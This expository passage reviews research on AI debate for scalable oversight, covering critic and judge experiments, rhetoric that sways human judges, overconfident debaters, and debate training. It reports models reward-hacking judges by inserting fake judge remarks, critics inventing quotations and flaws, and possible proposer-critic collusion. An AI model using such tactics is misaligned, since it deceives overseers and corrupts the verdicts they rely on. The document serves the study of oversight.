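They tested the critic by comparing how often its decision to agree or disagree was right with how often a judge who saw only the solution was right. In the gpt-oss pair the critic did slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it did only 0.7 points better, so neither judge could learn much from its critic. Whether the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't explain where debate helped, because this was true in all five pairs, including the two where debate didn't help. For a second specialist to help the grant officer, the specialist must be better than she is at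 reviewing projects, not just better at reviewing them than at designing them.

In one programming task, the program had to construct a tree, a branching network of points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. With n points the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge checked this by working out the minimum itself, built a three-point example that neither debater had mentioned, and rejected the program.

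The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another task. The correct output for an input of 0 was 1, and the critic warned that the program got this case wrong. The judge wrote out a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1, but the program had no such special case and would have printed 4. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained, and neither held in the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Both puzzle pairs gained but only one of the three code pairs did, so it is also hard to separate the effect of these conditions from differences in the tasks and in general ability.

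The gain also depends on the judge. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen pair a judge as strong as its critic, the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic. The original judge had been told to distrust the proposer and look for counterexamples. Simplifying those instructions reduced the benefit to 7.3 points, which the researchers regard as the more reliable estimate for that pair.

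It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. Their scores were within three points of their critics' scores, which could happen if they checked each critique carefully or if they copied the critic. The checking rates in the table come from another model's review of transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, so they reveal little about what the judge does when the critic is wrong. In a later analysis, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder anyway, but the researchers concluded that the judge was likely rubber-stamping.

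Two of the three pairs later tested on mathematics problems did better with debate than with consultancy. In one of those two, the gpt-oss pair, the judge did just as well when it saw the solution without any arguments, so the critic may only have undone the harm caused by the proposer's defence.

### A grader with an assistant

When Elasky and Nakasako discussed these results online, another debate researcher objected that the setup wasn't adversarial debate and sounded more like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a grading model with extra steps built around it. On this view, scalable oversight is meant to supervise models that may be trying to mislead the judge, so a test in which every model is free to be helpful leaves out the hard part.

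They agreed that their format was collaborative. They said they intended to train models under both this format and the zero-sum one, and proposed a reward for the collaborative one. When the proposer and the critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise.

The same researcher suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, since it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced. The reply to this objection was stronger, because plain accuracy also rose in the three successful pairs, by 7.6 points on the programming tasks and by about 11 on the puzzles.

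The objection matters more to a developer who wants to use the verdicts as a training reward than to the grant officer, who only needs an honest and competent second specialist. These experiments involved no training.

### A critique or a counterplan

Management researchers have studied similar arrangements in human groups for decades. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises the assumptions behind a recommended plan but need not propose another. In dialectical inquiry, somebody also proposes a counterplan, so the group hears a case for each. Choosing between these methods is much like choosing between an independent critic and two opposed advocates, except that a devil's advocate has an assigned side.

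In a 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear, and so was the comparison between the two techniques. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared both with ordinary consensus-seeking among middle managers. Both produced better decisions than consensus, and neither did better than the other. These results fit the view that most of the benefit comes from criticism and that a full opposing case adds little.

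*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers and their leaders. Managers may be better able than students to build a serious counterplan. But it is harder in a field study to know how the decision would have turned out without the counterplan.

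The manner of the criticism also matters. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants read a consultant's written critique of a plan, which was either objective or emotional and "carping". The objective critique led to better decisions. Groups that met in person and received the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives and chose the worst solutions, yet they reached agreement in the fewest rounds of voting. An officer who took quick agreement as a sign of a sound decision would therefore have been misled.

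### Assigned and chosen sides

A critic's choice of side gives the judge information even before the critic makes an argument. In the figures from Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen model's programs were correct 74% of the time overall, 91% when the critic agreed with the program and 15% when it disagreed. For Opus, the corresponding rates were 61%, 74% and 8%.

A judge that could not follow any of the arguments could still be well calibrated by stating those percentages, if it knew the critic's record on similar problems. It could not do this with an opponent that has to disagree every time, like the relentless critic in the previous section.

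Psychologists have found another drawback to assigning sides. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account of two experiments begun at Berkeley in 1998, describes how the researchers compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters who made identical arguments. In one experiment, groups of four people, separated by partitions at a table, discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose compensation for pain and suffering from eight ranges, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every real participant favoured a sum below $150,000.

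The other members' messages were pre-written. In some groups, one supposed member argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion. In others, that member argued for it because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. In a third set, everyone agreed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

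One explanation is that people discount what a devil's advocate says because they don't know whether the advocate believes it. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this by varying what groups knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who worked for the experimenters and typed from the same script each time. The dissenter was either sincere or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it.

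Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three forms of devil's advocacy, which did not differ from one another. Even an advocate who was known to believe the assigned position had less effect than a person who said the same thing unprompted, so uncertainty about the advocate's beliefs can't fully explain the difference. The 2018 account suggests that people know they can't persuade someone who is playing a part, and so engage with them differently.

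These experiments measured how people thought and how many solutions they produced, not whether they reached the right answer, and there is no agreed correct sum for pain and suffering. A grant officer deciding whether to fund a project may not need a longer list of alternatives, although more balanced thinking should help her. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied something closer to her task, the tendency to look for information that supports a preferred option. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or really disagreed, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent the bias, partly by affecting the group's confidence.

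An assigned critic can still be better than none. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which each team member held a different clue and the team could find the best option only by combining them. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, though they also had more personal conflict. The officer also can't order sincere dissent, so if every qualified specialist likes the project, she can only choose between an assigned critic and no critic.

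### Debaters who know the same things

Unlike the specialists in these examples, two copies of one AI model know the same things. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that debate between them adds nothing to what one could do alone. Young compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a training method in which a model assesses its own outputs against written principles.

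Young treats what each model knows as a set of directions in a mathematical space, and the quality of an answer as how far it points in one preferred direction. Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and η (eta) the value of the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. If debate combines everything the two know, then

advantage of debate = √(K² + η²) − K

If the models have identical knowledge, η is 0 and so is the advantage. With K at 0.8, the advantage is only 0.006 when η is 0.1, but 0.2 when η is 0.6. The advantage is therefore very small when the models' knowledge differs slightly, but it can be large when the difference is large. Young expects debate to be most useful between models with different specialist training.

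The proof assumes that quality is a single direction, that both models argue as well as possible, and that the judge scores every answer perfectly. The last assumption removes most of the reason for having a debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted an opponent with the same abilities because it could show a fallible judge where an argument went wrong, but Young's judge makes no mistakes and doesn't need that help. The result is about whether debate can find a better answer and doesn't establish whether debate can help someone recognise one.

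In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, some judges gained a great deal even though the proposer and critic were the same model. But the benefit came from a single critique, and Young says a single model can do one round of self-criticism without debate. Young also predicts that models with nearly the same knowledge will need only short debates, which agrees with the finding that rebuttals made no difference.

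Young also warns against giving advocates too much reason to win. Suppose two specialists each know half of what a good project design requires. If both share what they know, the design is worth 10. If both only argue for their own half, it is worth 6, and if one shares while the other argues, it is worth 2. Each specialist benefits from a better design but also gets a bonus of 5 for arguing.

If the specialist who goes first shares, the other does better by sharing too, since 10 is more than 2 + 5, and both get 10. If the first argues, the other also argues, and each gets 6 + 5 = 11. So the first argues, and the design ends up worth 6. Any bonus above 4, the gap between 10 and 6, has the same result. The example shows that competition can do harm, not that it usually does. The specialists are also improving a proposal together, which is a different job from telling the officer whether to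 accept it.

### Settling the disagreement first

In a July 2026 conference paper, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed that the two expert models try to settle their differences before the judge gives a verdict. They borrowed the idea from human mediation. The models start with different answers. On each turn, each model identifies the "crux", the premise or step on which they differ, reconsiders its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then answers the question.

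The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one model had started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading each model's arguments separately | 57.0% |
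| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have been right 50% of the time, so the debates gave these judges almost no help in deciding which model to believe. The judges did better when they read the two cases separately, which suggests that the rebuttals made their decisions worse. But these judges were very weak. When Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate did about 3 points better than disagreement resolution.

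Always taking the stronger model's answer would have been simpler and, on average, more accurate than either method, at 64.6%. Claude was right more often than GPT-4o on all three sets of questions, and Kimi more often than GLM. Disagreement resolution beat this rule for GLM and Kimi, 67.6% to 64.9%, but did worse for GPT-4o and Claude, 56.5% to 64.4%. The rule requires knowing which model is stronger, but past results would often show that.

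The judge had little influence on the outcome. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the models agreed on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap".

They prove that this method beats debate when the judge is weak enough, assuming that the experts are reasonably calibrated, follow instructions and reason reliably. Calibration matters because a well-calibrated expert seldom gives up a right answer for a wrong one. If an expert always picks the answer it thinks more likely, its probability is off by at least 0.5 whenever it picks wrong, which adds at least 0.25 to the squared error. The share of wrong choices is therefore at most four times the Brier score.

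In the experiment, the models sounded nearly as sure when they were wrong as when they were right, so their stated confidence did little to help the other models or the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Their Brier scores were around 0.1 when they ended a turn with the right answer and around 0.5 when they ended it with the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that calibration was good for the right moves and poor for the wrong ones, but a model that always said "high" confidence, which they counted as 75%, would get similar scores of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong.

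### Why a critic free to agree may not look hard

All these alternatives to debate depend on someone looking for flaws without being rewarded for finding them. Suppose that 80% of the applications the grant officer receives are sound. A specialist who calls every application sound will be right 80% of the time without reading any. A careful search costs the specialist $15 in effort. It finds the flaw in half of the unsound applications and never raises a false alarm, so it increases the specialist's accuracy to 90%.

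If the officer pays for correct assessments, she must offer $150 for each one before the extra 10% chance of being correct is worth $15 to the specialist. She will then pay $135 per application on average, mostly for agreeing that sound applications are sound. If she pays $150 only when the specialist finds a real flaw, the specialist has the same incentive to search, and she pays $15 per application on average. This is another form of Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for partisans. Paying this way works only if the officer can tell real flaws from invented ones.

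The reward that Elasky and Nakasako proposed online would restore some of this incentive, because a critic would gain only by disagreeing. It would also punish a critic for endorsing a wrong solution. But if the reward depends on the judge's verdict, the critic would be punished only if the judge noticed the error after both models had said the solution was correct.

Critics who are free to agree already miss many errors. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, they endorsed about a fifth to a half of the wrong solutions, depending on the model. Nobody had trained them to be agreeable, and some of the flaws were probably too hard for them to find. Two copies of a model are also likely to miss the same errors.

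Collusion is harder to deal with than laziness. A model could deliberately propose a flawed solution and then approve it as the critic, and a judge that had learned to trust agreement would become more confident in the solution. Jiang and colleagues assume honest experts and call for safeguards against errors on which experts collude. In a zero-sum debate, a critic that didn't point out the flaw would give up a chance to win.

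## The case that advocacy rewards persuasion

The main objection to opposed advocates is that the truth helps them only as far as it persuades the judge, and something else may persuade the judge more easily. A critic that is rewarded for every rejected proposal has a reason to report real flaws, but it has the same reason to report imaginary ones if the judge will believe them.

Suppose the specialist arguing against the grant earns $1,000 for each rejection. A week spent re-analysing the applicant's data would lead to one extra rejection in every five projects, so it is worth $200 on average. An afternoon spent adding technical vocabulary would lead to one extra rejection in every ten, so it is worth $100. A specialist with other paid work will add the vocabulary, because it earns more per hour. The supporter can undo the damage only by convincing the grant officer that the vocabulary adds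 nothing.

Letting advocates choose their side doesn't remove this incentive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* recorded which side four models favoured on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. It then described to each model a judge who would favour the other side, and asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the side they expected the judge to like.

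The same experiment provides some support for debate. The judge, whom the experimenters had told to be objective, found the models more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether arguing for the truth makes a model more persuasive, only that arguing sincerely did.

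### Rhetoric and human judges

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can sway people who hear both sides. Language models wrote a debate about each of four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then had the models rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: the debater organised its later arguments around facts it had already presented at the start.
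- Fallacies: the debater relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- Jargon: the debater used legal or forensic-sounding language that added no information.
- Verbosity: the debater used more words than the argument needed and added another supporting reason.

They applied each manipulation to each side in two versions, for a total of 68 debates including the four originals. Each of 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and named the culprit. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus.

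When the first speaker's case was manipulated, 66.9% of participants sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker's case was manipulated. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half of that 17.2-point gap, or 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people saw each kind. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this general type of rhetoric influences judges, but it can't show which kind works best.

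The researchers also used six language models as judges to select the manipulated debates. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. Untested jargon might therefore have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. But training also keeps whatever has worked on a judge, so the selection makes the experiment somewhat more relevant to trained debaters.

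A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the manipulation. The researchers left the opponent's original speeches unchanged, so the opponent rebutted an argument that the participants never saw. Supporters of debate would expect an opponent to point out a false dilemma. The researchers also never manipulated both sides at once, although two trained debaters would presumably learn the same tricks.

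In the unmanipulated debates, 70.8% of participants sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker's case was manipulated. The whole shift therefore came from debates in which the second speaker used the rhetoric. Only 72 people read an unmanipulated debate, so this pattern may be due to chance.

Participants named the right culprit only about 52% of the time, and about as often in the unmanipulated debates. People who are close to guessing are probably easier to sway than people who have found a good reason for their answer. Participants did much better when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than second (41%), a larger difference than any manipulation made. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so two easier stories could also explain the difference. The AI judge in the experiment on debaters' beliefs tended to favour whoever spoke second.

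Few participants noticed the rhetoric. When asked after the verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported biased reasoning, as did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This may mean that noticing manipulation helps judges resist it, or that people see it more readily in a case they have already rejected. Participants who had judged or taken part in debates before were no more accurate than those who had not.

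The participants' confidence was no guide to their accuracy either. Of the 369 participants, 107 rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. In the manipulated debates, more confident participants were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side. A grant officer whose confidence was equally unreliable could not improve her decisions by acting only when she felt sure.

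### Debaters who both expect to win

If the two specialists were AI debaters, the officer would learn very little by asking how confident each was and giving more weight to the surer one. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on policy questions between ten models of that period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its three speeches, every debater privately stated its chance of winning.

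Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100%. Debaters put their chances at an average of 72.9% after the opening speeches, before seeing the opponent's case, and 83.3% after the final speeches. By then the two estimates added up to about 167% on average, and in 61.7% of the debates both were above 75%.

| Who debated | Average stated chance of winning, first speech → last speech |
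|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% → 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% → 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that each had exactly a 50% chance | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Two copies, asked to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0% → 70.1% |

Even debaters who had been told the correct figure drifted away from it. Asking debaters to think about how they might lose slowed the rise in their confidence, but they were still overconfident from the start. Prasad and Nguyen could not check the figures against actual wins, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted their own verdicts. The overconfidence was clear without that check, since two opponents can't both have an 83% chance of winning.

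Suppose the officer adopts the supporter's 83% as her own forecast for every project, and half of the projects succeed. Her Brier score will be 0.36, worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% each time. If she knew that supporters always say about 83%, she could ignore the figure. The figure is useful to her only if advocates are more confident when they are right, even if they are too confident overall.

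Among models that discuss a problem together, stated confidence is only weakly related to being right. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the correlation between the two before any discussion ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, depending on the model. One model's confidence averaged only 1.6 points higher on a 100-point scale when it was right than when it was wrong. In more than half of the teams built from two of the models, every member stated exactly the same confidence.

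Discussion can make this worse. On difficult arithmetic problems, another model in that study was 9.3 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when it revised its work alone, but only 7.4 points more confident after a debate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. The models that ended with a wrong answer were almost 90% confident. The models in these two studies had no assigned sides. An advocate might state its confidence differently, because it has a position to defend and so more reason to exaggerate.

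Debate may also reward exaggeration. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect, a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent stated higher confidence. The experimenters could not rule out that the more confident arguments were simply better. If judges respond to the stated confidence itself, debaters will learn in training to state high confidence whatever the evidence. In 577 cases, however, the debate corrected a first speaker that was wrong and more than 90% confident.

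People who argue an assigned side also come to believe in it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions that assign sides at random. After the debaters had prepared for 15 minutes, the researchers asked them how likely their side was to win most of the parallel debates. Those debates took place in other rooms, so the answers reflected faith in the case rather than in their own skill. Debaters already rated their own side's case more highly than their opponents rated it. The gap was about the same after an hour of debate, although the debaters now counted more arguments for the other side.

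Schwardmann and colleagues paid the debaters for accurate estimates, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce the bias. The officer therefore can't solve her problem by asking the specialists what they sincerely think, because the sides she assigned them may have partly shaped their opinions. The competition's adjudicators also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side, so debaters may gain from persuading themselves.

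In the prover-estimator protocol described earlier, an estimator loses reward whenever the prover can exploit its probabilities. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters faced no such penalty for misjudging their chances. The judge in an ordinary debate has no comparable reason to trust an advocate's percentages.

### Critics that learn to object to everything

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. In the summer of 2026, two groups reported on whether debaters discover such tricks for themselves during training. Both trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Wells and colleagues found that the critic learned to mislead the judge, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that adding a critic made the judge harder to mislead.

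Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, as both proposer and critic, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the short version of the debate, the judge saw a solution and a critique. The long version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic. The critic always gained when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

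The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the long version, it also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions more often. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

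The solutions nevertheless kept improving. With the Llama judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training the proposer alone against the judge, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. The comparison comes from a single set of runs, and the researchers had spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for the single proposer. The results are therefore stronger evidence that solutions can improve while verdicts are bad than that debate is the better method.

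This combination is possible because training compares solutions with one another. For each problem, the proposer wrote several solutions, and training reinforced those that received a higher reward than the average for that problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still 25 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions.

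If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, that advantage would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing from the verdicts. The proposer can therefore tolerate a biased judge as long as the judge still distinguishes between proposals.

### A critic that keeps the proposer honest

Kenton had led the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy. For the new experiments, the team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and it stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

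Kenton and colleagues compared three protocols:

1. The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
2. The proposer writes a solution and a critic responds before the judge decides.
3. The proposer also gets to answer the critic before the judge decides.

One model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six of the eight accepted the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer on the correct answers, which should give roughly the best result possible.

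| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | The judge's verdicts during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Grew steadily less accurate |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Held up for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | No judge |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. That is only 2.1 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near the peak. A developer couldn't tell when to stop training on a task with no answer key, so a method that holds its gains is more useful than the 2.1-point improvement suggests.

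The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it penalises a judge for accepting or rejecting nearly everything.

Without a critic, the proposer hacked the judge crudely by inserting fake remarks from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to insert fake remarks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

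The critic became less honest during training. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered. It often conceded early on but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same way when told to make the strongest case against every solution. It convinced the judge when it pointed out steps the proposer had skipped. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, but those objections seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts. The judge remained reliable because it rejected most of the bad objections.

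Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend this arrangement in a post that shares the paper's title. They compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney", who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They were less happy that the critic used bold type and capital letters, and told the judge that it must reject solutions because of catastrophic and irrefutable flaws.

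### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In most runs, the researchers penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. One would expect this if a judge that rejects everything gives the proposer nothing to learn from.

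Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a blunt restraint because it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake at length. It is unclear how a developer would choose the limit for a task without an answer key. The developer would easily notice a critic that wins every debate, but might not notice that a limit is letting the judge's decisions slowly get worse.

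A further experiment, in which the researchers trained a critic with access to the correct answers, suggests why restraint is necessary. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth, including the truth that a solution was correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one is about what a judge can be brought to see, and in this experiment honest persuasion was harder to learn than classification.

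The judge needed more help when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it brought the proposer's accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic.

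The weaker judge also led the debaters to behave worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer was allowed to reply, it wrote in capital letters and accused the critic. The extra round still helped because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, even though neither side became more honest in its later speeches.

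Training also overrode the researchers' instructions to the proposer to give wrong answers. The proposer learned to ignore them and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. With the weaker judge, the researchers also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer's solutions still improved, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one told to do so. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win, so it can't be relied on with models that already collude.

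### Why the two training results differ

The two experiments differ in their findings about the judge, but they have more in common than their headline findings suggest. In both, the critic stopped conceding and learned to mislead, and the proposer's solutions improved.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The problems | Mostly within the model's reach from the start | Hard enough to leave room for improvement |
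| Limit on a critique | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the three-turn version |
| The judge during training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed about as accurate for much longer |
| The solutions | Improved | Improved |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team artificially handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Easy problems also leave a critic few real flaws to find. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic can win at most one debate in ten by reporting only real flaws, and must bluff to win any of the others.

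The word limit seems at least as important. When Kenton and colleagues removed it, keeping the same problems and models, their critic overwhelmed the judge. The judge's strength matters too, since weaker judges deteriorated faster in both experiments. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the two-turn debates where Kenton and colleagues' judge held up. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

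### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training runs are expensive and have many settings that can go wrong. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried best-of-N selection instead. A model writes N answers and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. As N grows, the chosen answer scores higher with the judge, as it would after more training, but the model itself doesn't change.

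The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model read each combination and estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers could then strengthen the proposer and the critic separately. A stronger proposer kept the solution rated highest after criticism, and a stronger critic kept the critique that lowered the rating most. The 28 problems came from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

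On the programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge liked best made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, even though the critic was told not to concede. Adding a reply from the proposer helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of the critic's first one made almost no difference on average.

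This last result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which a critic that was not trained alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. The amount of optimisation pressure on the proposer may explain the difference. A proposer that picks the best of 10 or 20 solutions has little opportunity to find a fixed critic's blind spots, whereas one that trains for thousands of attempts may learn to exploit them. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has started to exploit the fixed one. Selection also can't reveal a trick that works across many problems, such as impersonating the judge, unless the model already uses it.

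One of the published examples shows that selection for persuasiveness can reward an incorrect program. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point in a network. In the smallest case where it fails, three points lie in a line and the walker starts at the middle one. The first step reaches one end. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average, so the correct answer is 5, but the program's formula gives 6.

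The weaker critique of this program wrongly gave the answer as 6 and said the program had passed, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. The stronger critique wrongly gave the answer as 4 and said the program had failed, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%. Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The program was wrong, and the critic had picked a case that proves it, but the judge accepted a false calculation, and the same mistake about a correct program would have looked just as convincing.

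### Better proposals and less trustworthy verdicts

According to the 28-problem study, the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts favour better solutions on average. This applies to all these experiments. It helps a developer who wants a better proposer, but not someone who has to act on the verdict.

The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and the judge's acceptance rates again fall from 90% to 30% and from 40% to 5%.

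| | Before the critic learns to attack everything | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 81% | 50% |
| Chance that an accepted solution is correct | 84% | 93% |
| Chance that a rejected solution is correct | 28% | 63% |

An acceptance is now slightly stronger evidence that the solution is correct, because the solution has survived a fierce attack, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Someone who still takes an acceptance to mean an 84% chance that the solution is correct, and a rejection to mean 28%, will have a Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.15 before. Ignoring the judge and saying 70% every time would give a better score of 0.21. Someone who has worked out the new percentages can score 0.19, which is still worse than before because the judge is now less able to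 tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

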